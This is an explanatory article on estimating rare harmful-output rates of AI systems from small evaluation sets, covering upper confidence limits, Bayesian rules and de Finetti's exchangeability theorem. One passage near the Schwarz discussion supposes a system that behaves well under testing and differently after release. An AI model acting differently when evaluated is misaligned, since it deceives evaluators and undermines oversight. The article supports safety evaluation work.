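# Predicting rare AI failures from a few evaluation trials: Bayesian and frequency rules

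## The prediction problem and its terms

Developers and outside evaluators test an AI system before release by running it on a set of prompts and counting the harmful outputs. Predicting rare failures from such a test requires statistical inference from a few hundred observed outcomes to a far larger number of future ones. The running example is a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful output, followed by a release in which people use the system a million times. AdvBench, a widely cited public set of adversarial prompts, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026) works through the same case in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

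If anything, the example understates the usual gap between test and use. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day. Anthropic's summary of the paper, also titled *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, describes a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training) that fails in thousands of test attempts but succeeds at least once in a million real ones.

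### Three questions about one clean test

"How safe is it, given a clean test?" can mean at least three things:

- How probable is it that the next output is harmful?
- How high could the long-run rate of harmful outputs be?
- How probable is at least one harmful output in the next million uses?

An upper bound answers the question about the long-run rate. The familiar error bar doesn't work here. Evaluators usually compute it from the observed share of failures, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it shrinks to zero width when every outcome is the same. After 520 clean outputs, it would imply that the rate is exactly zero. Using a standard method that does work in this case, Kaur calculates an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't predict how many failures will occur, because it is compatible both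 with a rate of one in 174, which would produce about 5,700 harmful outputs in a million uses, and with a rate of zero, which would produce none.

People often confuse confidence intervals with credible intervals. Bowyer and colleagues distinguish them by what "95%" means. If a test were repeated many times, about 95% of the confidence intervals computed from it would contain the true rate. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the data and a prior opinion.

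Two evaluators can also agree on the probability that the next output will be a failure but disagree on the probability of at least one failure in the next million outputs. Suppose one evaluator is sure that the system fails at random, with a probability of one in a million per use. The other thinks the system is almost certainly flawless, but allows one chance in a thousand that it has a defect that causes a failure once in a thousand uses. Both give the next output a one-in-a-million probability of failure, and both expect an average of one failure over a million uses. But the first evaluator puts the probability of at least one failure in those million uses at 63%, while the second puts it at 0.1%, with about a thousand failures if the defect is real. Where a single failure would be a catastrophe, these two probabilities call for different decisions, even though the probability for the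 next output is the same.

### Trials, records and failure rates

A *trial* is one run of the tested system, which a fixed rule scores as a failure or not. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (2026)* reports results under three scoring rules. The strictest counts only harmful outputs, the middle one also counts outputs in which the model did not refuse, and the broadest counts all of these plus gibberish. The same outputs can therefore give three different failure counts.

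The unit counted as a trial matters just as much. Kaur takes an example from the model card (the developer's published description) of Anthropic's Claude 2. Of 328 test prompts, four led to a response scored as more harmful than a reference refusal. If each prompt is a trial, the failure rate is 4 in 328, or about 1.2%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Users receive responses, so the rate that concerns them is the failure rate per response, which can't be calculated from the card. In the running example, each prompt gets one response, so the two counts agree.

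The *record* is the sequence of observed outcomes, with *n* trials and *k* failures. Here n = 520 and k = 0, which makes it a *clean record*. The *failure rate*, θ, is the long-run share of trials that fail, so θ = 0.0001 means an average of one failure in 10,000 trials. Evaluators know the record but usually not the failure rate. The rate depends on the prompts and the scoring rule as well as the system, so a stricter judge can raise it even if the system stays the same.

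### From a rate to a record

The simplest model treats the outcomes as *independent trials with a fixed rate*. Every trial has the same probability θ of failing, and if θ is known, earlier outcomes don't help predict the next one. If θ = 0.1, the probability of no failures in two trials is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For n trials, the probability of no failures is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure in m later uses is 1 − (1 − θ)ᵐ, and the expected number of failures in those uses is m × θ.

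A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 94.9% chance (0.9999^520) of completing all 520 trials without a failure, but it would fail about 100 times in a million uses. The table extends the calculation to other rates, assuming that the prompts in use resemble those in the test.

| Failure rate | Chance that 520 trials are clean | Expected failures in a million uses | Chance of at least one failure in a million uses |
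|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 10,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 100 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.95% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.995% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

A clean record is strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, since a system with that rate would almost never produce one. It does little to distinguish between the lower rates in the table. A rate of one in 10,000 brings a thousand times as much harm as one in 10 million, but the chances of passing are 94.9% and 99.995%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure at a rate of one in 10,000, an evaluator would need close to 30,000 trials, according to Kaur. This arithmetic underlies the warning in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models (2026)* that events nobody observed during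 development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

Rates of this size occur in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured misbehavior in ChatGPT traffic with fixed graders and found one type at 35.2 per 100,000 after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At that rate, a 520-trial test would find no cases about five times in six. The threshold they set in advance for detecting a new kind of misbehavior was about 0.003%, or 3 per 100,000. At that rate, the test would find no cases more than 98% of the time.

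Treating trials as independent, with a fixed failure rate, is an idealization. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses the product of query volume and failure probability only as a first approximation, one that ignores correlated failures and users who adapt their attacks. Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability of producing the bad behavior. They calculate the chance of at least one failure by multiplying the probabilities that each query does not produce the behavior, then subtracting the result from one. Under this model, a single query that fails half the time can add more to the overall risk than thousands that almost never fail.

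### From a record to a rate

So far the reasoning has run from a known rate to a probable record, but an evaluator has to reason from the record to the rate. Kyburg (1993), in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, recalls that early twentieth-century statisticians called these direct and inverse inference, and regarded the inverse kind as suspect. He also gives an undisputed example. One urn holds a white ball and a black ball, and another holds one white and two black. Someone picks an urn with equal probability and draws a black ball from it. Drawing a black ball lowers the probability of the two-ball urn from 1/2 to 3/7, because the chance of drawing black is 1/2 from that urn and 2/3 from the other.

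The same steps apply to failure rates and introduce the remaining terms. Suppose an evaluator thinks only two rates are possible, one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and finds them equally plausible before the test. Real opinions are rarely this simple, but two rates are enough to show the mechanism.

The *prior* is the probability distribution over failure rates held before the test, here 0.5 on each rate.

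The *likelihood* of a rate is the probability of the record if that rate were the true one. For the clean record, it is 0.949 at a rate of one in 10,000 and 0.594 at one in 1,000. These likelihoods are not probabilities of the rates, so they need not add up to one. A likelihood of 0.949 does not mean there is a 94.9% probability that the true rate is one in 10,000.

The *probability of the record* is the probability, assigned before the test, of observing exactly this record. It is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the prior: 0.5 × 0.949 + 0.5 × 0.594 = 0.772. For a clean record, it is written *q*.

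The *posterior* is the probability distribution over rates after the test. Bayes' theorem calculates it as prior × likelihood ÷ probability of the record. The rate of one in 10,000 has a posterior probability of 0.5 × 0.949 ÷ 0.772, or 0.615, and the rate of one in 1,000 has the remaining 0.385.

The *predictive probability* is the probability that the next trial fails, given the record. It is the average of the two failure rates, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Here that is 0.615 × 0.0001 + 0.385 × 0.001, or about 0.00045 (one in 2,240). Before the test it was one in 1,820, so the 520 clean outputs lowered the evaluator's estimate by less than a fifth.

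Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that the trials are independent only *given* the rate. If they were independent unconditionally, earlier outcomes would not change the probability of the next one, and the evaluator could learn nothing from the record. An evaluator who is certain that the rate is one in 10,000 still predicts one in 10,000 after 520 clean outputs, and would have to do so even after 520 harmful ones. An evaluator who is unsure of the rate can learn about it from each outcome, and so better predict the next. Bruno de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, approached prediction through exchangeability, a weaker condition than independence, which requires only that every reordering of the same outcomes be equally probable.

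The urn case is uncontroversial because the set-up fixes the prior. An AI system is not drawn from a stock of systems with known failure rates, which raises Kyburg's question of where the prior could come from. Classical statisticians go further and do not assign the rate a probability at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains that they take probabilities to be physical frequencies or tendencies of repeatable events, whereas a hypothesis about a rate is simply true or false.

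### Frequency rules, Bayesian rules and the probability of the record

This disagreement leads to two families of rules. Frequency rules use the observed counts without a prior. The simplest, the straight rule, predicts failure with probability k/n, which is zero after the clean test. Bayesian rules average over the possible failure rates, weighted by the posterior. The best-known is Laplace's rule of succession, which Zabell (1989) derives from the assumption that all rates are equally likely beforehand. It gives (k+1)/(n+2), or one in 522, while the evaluator's prediction from the same clean record is one in 2,240.

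The families also differ in that Bayes' theorem divides by *q*, while the straight rule doesn't use it. *q* is defined for the exact sequence of outcomes. This makes no difference for a clean record, because only one sequence of 520 trials has no failures, but it matters when there is one failure. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the probability of a single failure at one particular place in the sequence is 0.0006, while the probability of a single failure anywhere is 0.31.

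Now suppose a second evaluator considers the same two rates but starts with odds of nine to one in favor of one in 10,000. For this evaluator, q is 0.914 instead of 0.772, and the predictive probability after the clean test is about one in 6,300 instead of one in 2,240. The second evaluator found the record less surprising and also makes the more optimistic prediction. Asking whether the probability of the observed record matters means asking whether q itself bears on the next output or is only a by-product of calculating the prediction from the priors and likelihoods.

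## Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The evaluator who weighed two possible failure rates assumed that the trials are independent once the rate is fixed. In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti showed that an evaluator can reach the same calculation without starting from a rate. The evaluator only has to judge that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, and that this would hold for an unlimited number of trials.

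### Exchangeable and independent trials

Write the outcomes as X₁, …, Xₙ, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The trials are *exchangeable* for an evaluator if

P(X₁ = e₁, …, Xₙ = eₙ) = P(X₁ = e_σ(1), …, Xₙ = e_σ(n))

for every sequence of zeros and ones e₁, …, eₙ and every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n. Two pass-or-fail records are reorderings of each other exactly when they contain the same number of failures. The evaluator therefore gives the same probability to all records with the same k. A test of 520 trials has about 3.4 × 10¹⁵⁶ possible records but only 521 possible failure counts, so the judgment reduces an unmanageable number of probabilities to 521.

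Independent trials with a known failure rate θ are always exchangeable, because the probability of a particular record of k failures in n trials is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which depends on the number of failures and not on their order. But exchangeable trials need not be independent. For the evaluator who gives even odds to rates of one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, the trials are exchangeable, since a failure followed by a pass is as probable as a pass followed by a failure, but they are not independent. A failure on the first trial would raise this evaluator's prediction for the second from 0.00055 to 0.00092, whereas someone certain of the rate would keep the same prediction.

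This can happen even if the first output has no physical effect on the second. Fortini and Petrone describe exchangeability as expressing a person's information, not a property of the mechanism. In their example, someone draws balls with replacement from an urn whose composition is fixed but unknown. That person reasons as if the composition had first been chosen at random, although it was not.

Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the idea of exchangeability to the English logician W. E. Johnson, who introduced it before de Finetti, in 1924, as the "Permutation-Postulate". Earlier writers had argued over whether observing nature is like drawing balls from an urn. Zabell argues that Johnson's postulate gives a precise answer, which is that the comparison holds to the extent that the observer judges the instances exchangeable. Some tests don't meet this condition. For example,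 if several outputs come from one conversation and one failure makes the next output more likely to fail, two adjacent failures are more probable than two distant ones, so the order matters.

### Why de Finetti needed the notion

De Finetti held that every probability is some person's degree of belief. Gillies, in the textbook chapter *The subjective theory*, explains how bets can measure such a belief. A person names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if an event occurs, without knowing whether the other party will choose to buy or sell at that price. Someone who knew in advance could gain by naming a price above or below the one they considered fair.

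Suppose an evaluator sets a price of 30 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if the next output is harmful, and 80 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if it is not. An opponent can sell the evaluator both tickets for $1.10 and will pay out only $1, whatever the output is. De Finetti and Frank Ramsey independently proved that a person is safe from such sure losses if and only if their prices obey the rules of probability. De Finetti called these prices coherent. Two people with the same evidence can both have coherent prices and still disagree about how likely a harmful output is.

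Some probabilities seem too objective to be degrees of belief. Gillies's examples are the probabilities for a carefully balanced die and for a uranium isotope decaying within a year. Ramsey accepted a second, objective kind of probability for such cases, while de Finetti tried to explain them as degrees of belief too. An AI system's failure rate raises the same difficulty. Evaluators call the rate unknown, but if a probability is just one's own degree of belief, it's hard to see what they don't know.

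The usual description of a coin with an unknown bias is "independent events with fixed but unknown probability". De Finetti called this definition "nebulous and unsatisfactory" in his 1937 essay, a remark that Hintikka (1970) singles out in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*. The word "independent" is as awkward for de Finetti as "unknown". He explained in a later article that "independent" means "devoid of influence on my opinion" to a subjectivist, yet anyone unsure of a coin's bias will change their opinion as they see the results of the tosses.

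De Finetti contrasted the coin with an urn of unknown composition. Anyone can open the urn and count the black balls, so it makes sense to say that someone doesn't know their share, but the coin has no hidden composition to check. A fixed list of prompts with one stored output for each resembles the urn, while a language model that generates a fresh random output for every user is closer to the coin. Exchangeability suits both because it concerns only sequences of outcomes, which people can observe and bet on.

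### A finite sequence as draws from an urn

Suppose an evaluator judges N trials exchangeable, and let wⱼ be the probability that exactly j of them fail. There are C(N, j) possible records with j failures, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the N trials. Exchangeability makes these records equally probable, so each has probability wⱼ ÷ C(N, j).

Now suppose there are N + 1 urns, numbered from 0 to N, and urn j contains j balls marked "fail" and N − j marked "pass". Someone picks urn j with probability wⱼ and draws all its balls at random without replacement. Every order of the marks is equally likely, so each record with j failures has probability wⱼ ÷ C(N, j), as it does under the exchangeable opinion. This proves the finite representation theorem: every exchangeable opinion about N trials is a mixture of draws without replacement from urns. The weights are unique because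 wⱼ is the probability of j failures. Conversely, any weights that add up to one produce an exchangeable opinion.

Zabell considers a case with four trials and equal weights, so each of the five urns has probability 1/5. These weights give Laplace's rule of succession, (k + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying the successive predictions gives the probability of a whole record. For fail, pass, fail, fail, the product is 1/20, and it is the same for the other three orders of three failures and one pass.

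| Order of outcomes | Successive predictions | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|
| fail, pass, fail, fail | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 | 1/20 |
| pass, fail, fail, fail | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 | 1/20 |
| fail, fail, pass, fail | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 | 1/20 |
| fail, fail, fail, pass | 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 | 1/20 |

The denominators of the four predictions are always 2, 3, 4 and 5. The three failures contribute numerators of 1, 2 and 3, and the pass contributes 1, wherever it comes. Changing the order therefore changes the individual predictions but not their product, which is 1/20. The four records with three failures and one pass have a total probability of 4/20, or 1/5, which is the weight on the urn with three failures.

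### An infinite sequence as trials at an unknown rate

Suppose next that the trials could continue forever, and that the evaluator judges the first n of them exchangeable for every n. De Finetti's infinite theorem has two parts. With probability one, the share of failures settles down to some limit, θ. And there is exactly one probability distribution μ over θ for which

P(a given record with k failures in n trials) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

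The expression θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the likelihood of the rate θ, and the integral averages it over all rates, weighted by μ. For the evaluator with two possible rates, μ puts half its weight on each, and the integral for the clean record is the sum that gave q = 0.772.

A rate appears because taking a few balls out of a very large urn hardly changes its composition. If an urn holds a million balls and 100 of them are failures, the chance of seeing no failures in 520 draws is 94.933% with replacement and 94.931% without. As the urns grow, draws without replacement come to resemble independent trials, the share of failures in an urn becomes the rate, and the weights on the urns become a distribution over rates.

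Laplace derived his rule by assuming that every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely. In 1799 the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier derived the same rule from equally probable urns. The nineteenth-century historian Isaac Todhunter thought the coincidence "remarkable". Zabell explains it with the finite theorem. If all rates are equally likely, then every failure count from 0 to N has probability 1/(N + 1), as it does with equally probable urns. The probabilities of the counts determine an exchangeable opinion, so the two procedures assign the same probability to every record of N trials.

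If an evaluator accepts exchangeability, n and k contain everything in the record that bears on later trials, so a test report can leave out the order of the outcomes. The theorem also lets the evaluator speak of an unknown failure rate without assuming it is a hidden physical quantity. The rate is the limit that the observed frequency would reach, and the prior is the evaluator's opinion about that limit. Fortini and Petrone warn that the usual notation can wrongly suggest that a true distribution generates the data, when the theorem concerns only the structure of a person's opinions.

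De Finetti also saw the theorem as an answer to David Hume's question of why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. After a long enough record, a person who judges past and future trials exchangeable must expect later frequencies close to the observed one, almost regardless of their initial beliefs. De Finetti called such a record "a rich enough experience", a phrase Hintikka quotes.

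For rare failures, 520 trials are too few to bring different exchangeable opinions into agreement. After the clean test, the predictions of Laplace's rule and of the two evaluators with different priors still range from one in 522 to one in 6,300. All three come from exchangeable opinions that differ only in μ, which the theorem does not restrict. Johnson also needed more than exchangeability to derive a definite rule, so he added a second postulate, that all proportions are equally likely before any observation. Hintikka observes that it remains unclear which exchangeable opinions count as rational learning from experience. Certainty about a single rate, for instance, satisfies the definition of exchangeability but rules out learning.

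### Why finite exchangeability is weaker

An exchangeable sequence is guaranteed to be a mixture of independent trials only if it can be extended indefinitely. Suppose exactly one of two trials will fail, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. The trials are exchangeable, but no distribution over the failure rate θ can reproduce them. In a mixture of independent trials, the probability that both fail is the average of θ². Here that probability is zero, so θ would have to be zero with certainty, and then neither trial could fail. The sequence also cannot be extended to a third exchangeable trial, because every pair would have to differ, as the first pair does, and at least two of any three pass-or-fail outcomes must match.

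In this example a pass makes the next failure certain. Under the infinite theorem a pass can never raise the probability of failure, so the bounds on a prediction after a clean record differ between the two cases. Milder versions occur in ordinary testing. Suppose exactly five of the 520 prompts in a fixed set make a system fail, and an evaluator who knows this runs them in random order. The system has a 5 in 520 chance of failing on the first prompt, or 0.96%. If it fails, its chance of failing on the second drops to 4 in 519, or 0.77%, because one of the five bad prompts is gone.

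Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, proved how quickly this difference shrinks. If the first n trials belong to an exchangeable sequence of N trials, each with c possible outcomes, some mixture of independent trials approximates the probabilities for those n trials to within 2cn/N in variation distance, which limits how far the two sets of probabilities can disagree about any event. With two outcomes, a test of 520 trials and a million later uses, the limit is 4 × 520 ÷ 1,000,520, or about 0.002. With only a thousand later uses, the limit is 1.37, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

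When the number of possible outcomes is infinite, Diaconis and Freedman obtain the bound n(n − 1)/N instead. This weaker bound applies to an evaluator who records the full text of every output, since the possible texts are practically endless. In the running example it is 0.27.

Even a long finite sequence can be evidence against independence with a constant rate without being evidence against exchangeability. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) considers 1,000 coin tosses with exactly 500 heads. If the tosses are independent and have a constant rate of heads, the probability of this result is at most 2.52%, whatever the rate. If the tosses are only assumed to be exchangeable, the probability can be 1. A statistician who had decided beforehand to look for an exact tie would therefore have significant evidence against independence at the usual 5%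 level, but none against exchangeability. An AI test could produce such a tie if its designers chose 500 prompts that they knew would cause a failure and 500 that they knew would not, and then shuffled them.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, Vovk shows that the largest possible ratio between the two probabilities grows only as the square root of the number of trials, but it grows exponentially when the outcomes have many possible values. For example, seven exchangeable observations, each a whole number from 1 to 7, can be certain to all be different. Seven independent draws from a single distribution are all different with a probability of at most about 0.6%.

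Andrei Kolmogorov objected to using infinite sequences in discussions of real applications, because nobody ever observes one. Vovk replies that de Finetti's theorem still applies when nobody has fixed the number of observations in advance and the judgment of exchangeability covers any that might follow. Use of a released AI system has no set end, so it fits that description better than a test of 520 prompts does.

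### Schwarz's objection from patterned sequences

Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* (2025) that a rational person would not hold exchangeable opinions. Suppose 20 coin tosses alternate perfectly, starting with heads. Schwarz thinks heads is now more likely on the next toss, because the coin may well keep alternating. After the irregular sequence THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, which also has ten heads and ten tails, heads and tails seem equally likely.

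Exchangeability rules out this difference. The probability of heads after a record is the probability of the record followed by heads, divided by the probability of the record. The two records are reorderings of each other, and they still are when heads is added to the end of each. Exchangeability therefore makes both the numerator and the denominator the same for the two records, so the predictions must be equal.

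A very small suspicion of a pattern is enough to cause the conflict. Suppose someone assigns a probability of one in a million to strict alternation starting with heads, and otherwise believes that the coin is fair. A fair coin produces any particular sequence of 20 tosses with probability 1 in 1,048,576, so after 20 alternating tosses the two hypotheses are almost equally probable. The probability of heads next is then about 76%, compared with 50% after the irregular sequence.

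The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey, who both defended de Finetti's approach, suggest replacing exchangeability with a weaker symmetry. One candidate is Markov exchangeability, under which two records are equally probable if they start with the same outcome and contain the same number of each kind of step, such as tails followed by heads. This distinguishes the alternating sequence, in which heads followed tails nine times out of nine, from the irregular one, in which heads followed tails six times out of nine. But a count of single steps can't capture a repeating pattern of two heads and one tail, where the toss after a head depends on the toss before that head. Schwarz thinks that a rational opinion is a mixture of stable chances, fixed patterns, Markov processes and other possibilities, and that such a mixture has none of the proposed symmetries.

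Schwarz tentatively offers a repair. The person first assigns some probability to a finite list of patterned sequences, with more for simple patterns than for complicated ones. Conditional on none of these patterns holding, the person's opinion is a mixture of independent trials at an unknown rate. Strictly speaking, this conditional opinion isn't exchangeable, because it rules out the patterned sequences but allows other orderings of the same outcomes. Schwarz argues that the mixture representation still holds, since a finite set of infinite sequences has probability zero under the chance hypotheses. De Finetti's theorem then describes only this conditional part of the person's opinion, not the probability assigned to the patterns.

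The objection counts against a general requirement that rational opinions be exchangeable. It is much weaker against someone who has good reason to judge a particular set of trials exchangeable, and evaluators can often create such a reason. Vovk points out that randomly permuting a sequence of data makes it exchangeable. An evaluator who runs the test prompts in random order, each in a fresh session, has little reason to expect a pattern in the order of the failures.

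Reordering a test record with no failures leaves it unchanged, so Schwarz's comparison doesn't arise within the test, but it does once the evaluator treats the test and the later uses as one sequence. Suppose that 100 of 1,520 trials fail, and that the first 520 trials are the test. If all 1,520 trials are exchangeable, the chance that all 100 failures come after the test is about one in 10¹⁹. Someone who suspects that the system behaves well under test and differently afterwards will put the chance far higher. Shuffling the trials can't settle the disagreement, because the later uses haven't happened yet. Anyone with that suspicion has to assign a separate probability to a change in behavior after the test, much as Schwarz does with his patterns.

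## Frequency rules and upper confidence limits

Evaluators who use de Finetti's theorem must each supply a prior, but frequency rules don't require one. The straight rule predicts a failure rate equal to the number of failures divided by the number of trials. An upper confidence limit is a bound on the failure rate, calculated from the same counts by a method that sets the bound too low at most a chosen fraction of the time.

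### Reichenbach's defense of the straight rule

In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended the straight rule as a response to Hume's problem. In his version, an observer who has seen n trials posits that the frequency will stay within a small margin δ of its observed value, however long the trials go on. In an example from Briesen's *In Defence of Science*, 800 of 1,000 people who ate death cap mushrooms died, so the rule puts the long-run share of deaths at about 80%. Reichenbach compared a posit to a bet on a horse, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*. The bettor acts as if the horse will win without claiming to know that it will. If later trials push the frequency outside the margin, the observer makes a new posit.

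Reichenbach agreed with Hume that nobody can prove that past frequencies will persist. He argued instead that the straight rule is the best bet available because it will find the limiting frequency if there is one. No method can find a limit that doesn't exist, but if the frequency has a limit, an observer who keeps correcting the posit will at some point get within δ of it and stay there.

Reaching the limit could take any number of trials, and critics object, quoting John Maynard Keynes, that "in the long run we are all dead". Briesen doesn't think the objection is decisive, because it can be rational to use a method without ever knowing whether it has reached the limit. The objection is more serious for an evaluator who has to decide about a release after 520 trials.

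Infinitely many other rules converge to the same limit as the straight rule, because any correction that shrinks to zero as n grows can be added to k/n. After 520 clean trials, a correction of 1/n gives a prediction of one in 520, and a correction of 1/√n gives one in 23. Laplace's rule of succession is also one of these rules, since it differs from k/n by (1 − 2k/n)/(n + 2), which shrinks to zero. Reichenbach's argument supports all of them equally. He preferred the straight rule because it is simpler to handle, and Briesen adds that the other rules only work because they approach it. But Reichenbach held that this kind of simplicity has no bearing on truth, so simplicity is no reason to expect the straight rule to be more accurate after 520 trials.

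Briesen considers a different objection the most damaging. A soothsayer with perfect foresight could predict who would die even if the share of deaths never settled toward a limit, so not every method fails when there is no limit. Reichenbach replied that an observer could apply the straight rule to the soothsayer's record of correct predictions. Briesen points out that this gives the observer a reason to trust the soothsayer, but doesn't yet explain why anyone should use the straight rule to predict the deaths themselves.

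### Why the straight rule fails for rare failures

After a clean record, the straight rule gives failure a probability of zero, whether the record has one trial or a million. An evaluator who set betting prices this way would give away a ticket that pays $1 if the next output is harmful, and so could lose money but never make any. If evaluators apply the rule from the first trial onward, it treats the second output as certain to match the first. It therefore gives zero probability to every record that contains both passes and failures, including those in which a rare failure appears.

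The straight rule is correct on average, though. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses and many evaluators each test it 520 times. About 95% of them see no failures and estimate a rate of zero. The rest see at least one failure and estimate a rate of one in 520 or more, which is at least 19 times too high. The average estimate is one in 10,000, although no individual estimate is close to that.

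Allowing a margin of error, as Reichenbach does, doesn't solve the problem. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the posit of zero after a clean test is correct whether the true rate is one in 100 or one in 10 million, so it doesn't show which is true. With a margin of one in 100,000, the posit is wrong if the true rate is one in 10,000. Unlike a confidence limit, his argument doesn't specify how many trials justify a given margin.

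### The upper limit after a clean record

The probability of n clean trials, (1 − p)ⁿ at a failure rate of p, falls as the rate rises. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which it has dropped to exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 trials with no failures, 0.05^(1/520) is 0.99426, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.99426, or 0.57% (one in 174). Kaur calculates the same bound. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 520 trials without a failure.

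Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This simpler formula is called the *rule of three*. For 520 trials it gives 0.58%, almost the same as the exact limit. It is less accurate for small tests. After 10 clean trials it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%, but by 30 trials the two are 10% and 9.5%.

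The rule became known through medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it to 1975 in the medical literature and describes its origin as unknown. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline with no fatal accidents.

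The main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) is a report on a new contrast agent that described 167 patients with no serious reaction. Radiologists knew that an older agent caused such a reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. The old agent would have had a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the report was hardly evidence that the new one was safer.

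Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made the same point to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Endoscopic surgery was growing rapidly at the time, and surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths.

### The limit when a test finds failures

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson worked out limits for any number of failures in 1934. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for k failures in n trials is the rate p at which the probability of k *or fewer* failures is 5%:

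P(0 failures) + P(1 failure) + … + P(k failures) = 0.05,

where P(j failures) = C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. When k = 0, only the first term remains, and the equation is the one for a clean record.

If one of the 520 outputs is harmful, the equation becomes (1 − p)⁵²⁰ + 520 × p × (1 − p)⁵¹⁹ = 0.05. It has no simple algebraic solution, but a computer can solve it by trying values of p. At p = 0.00909, the two terms are 0.0087 and 0.0413, which add up to 0.05. The limit is therefore 0.91%, or one in 110.

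| Failures in 520 trials | Straight rule | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.57% (1 in 174) |
| 1 | 0.19% (1 in 520) | 0.91% (1 in 110) |
| 2 | 0.38% (1 in 260) | 1.21% (1 in 83) |
| 5 | 0.96% (1 in 104) | 2.01% (1 in 50) |

A single failure takes the straight rule from "never" to one in 520, but raises the upper limit by only about 60%.

Many reports give a two-sided 95% interval instead of a one-sided upper limit, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For the Claude 2 test, in which four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response, Kaur calculates an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. After 520 trials with no failures, the upper end of the two-sided interval is 0.71%, while the one-sided limit is 0.57%, so readers need to know which kind of limit a report uses.

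When a test finds no failures, the lower end of the confidence interval is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a major limitation of the method. When a harmful output is rare, showing that its probability is above zero takes an enormous number of samples.

### What 95% confidence means

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, define the confidence level as the percentage of repeated samples in which the limits are correct. Because failures come in whole numbers, the exact method's limits can't always be correct in exactly 95% of samples, but they are always correct in at least 95%.

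*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, includes a short proof that the upper limit falls below the true failure rate in at most 5% of tests. The limit is below the true rate only when the test produces so few failures that a system with that rate would produce that number or fewer less than 5% of the time. This holds for every possible rate, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the rate or have a prior belief about it.

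For a system that fails once in 100 uses, the table shows that a 520-trial test gives a limit below the true rate after zero failures (0.57%) or one failure (0.91%), but not after two (1.21%). The chance of seeing zero or one failure is 3.4%, so the limit is too low that often. For a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, the limit is never too low, because the lowest limit the test can produce is one in 174. At the rates that matter most for rare failures, a "95%" limit from this test is therefore correct 100% of the time, and usually far above the true rate. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require exact intervals because the actual level of confidence never falls below the stated one.

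It is a mistake to read the upper confidence limit as a 95% probability that this particular system fails less than once in 174 uses. Hanley (2026) observes in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print* that misreadings of confidence intervals remain common despite teachers' warnings. The error in this case can be large, as an example shows.

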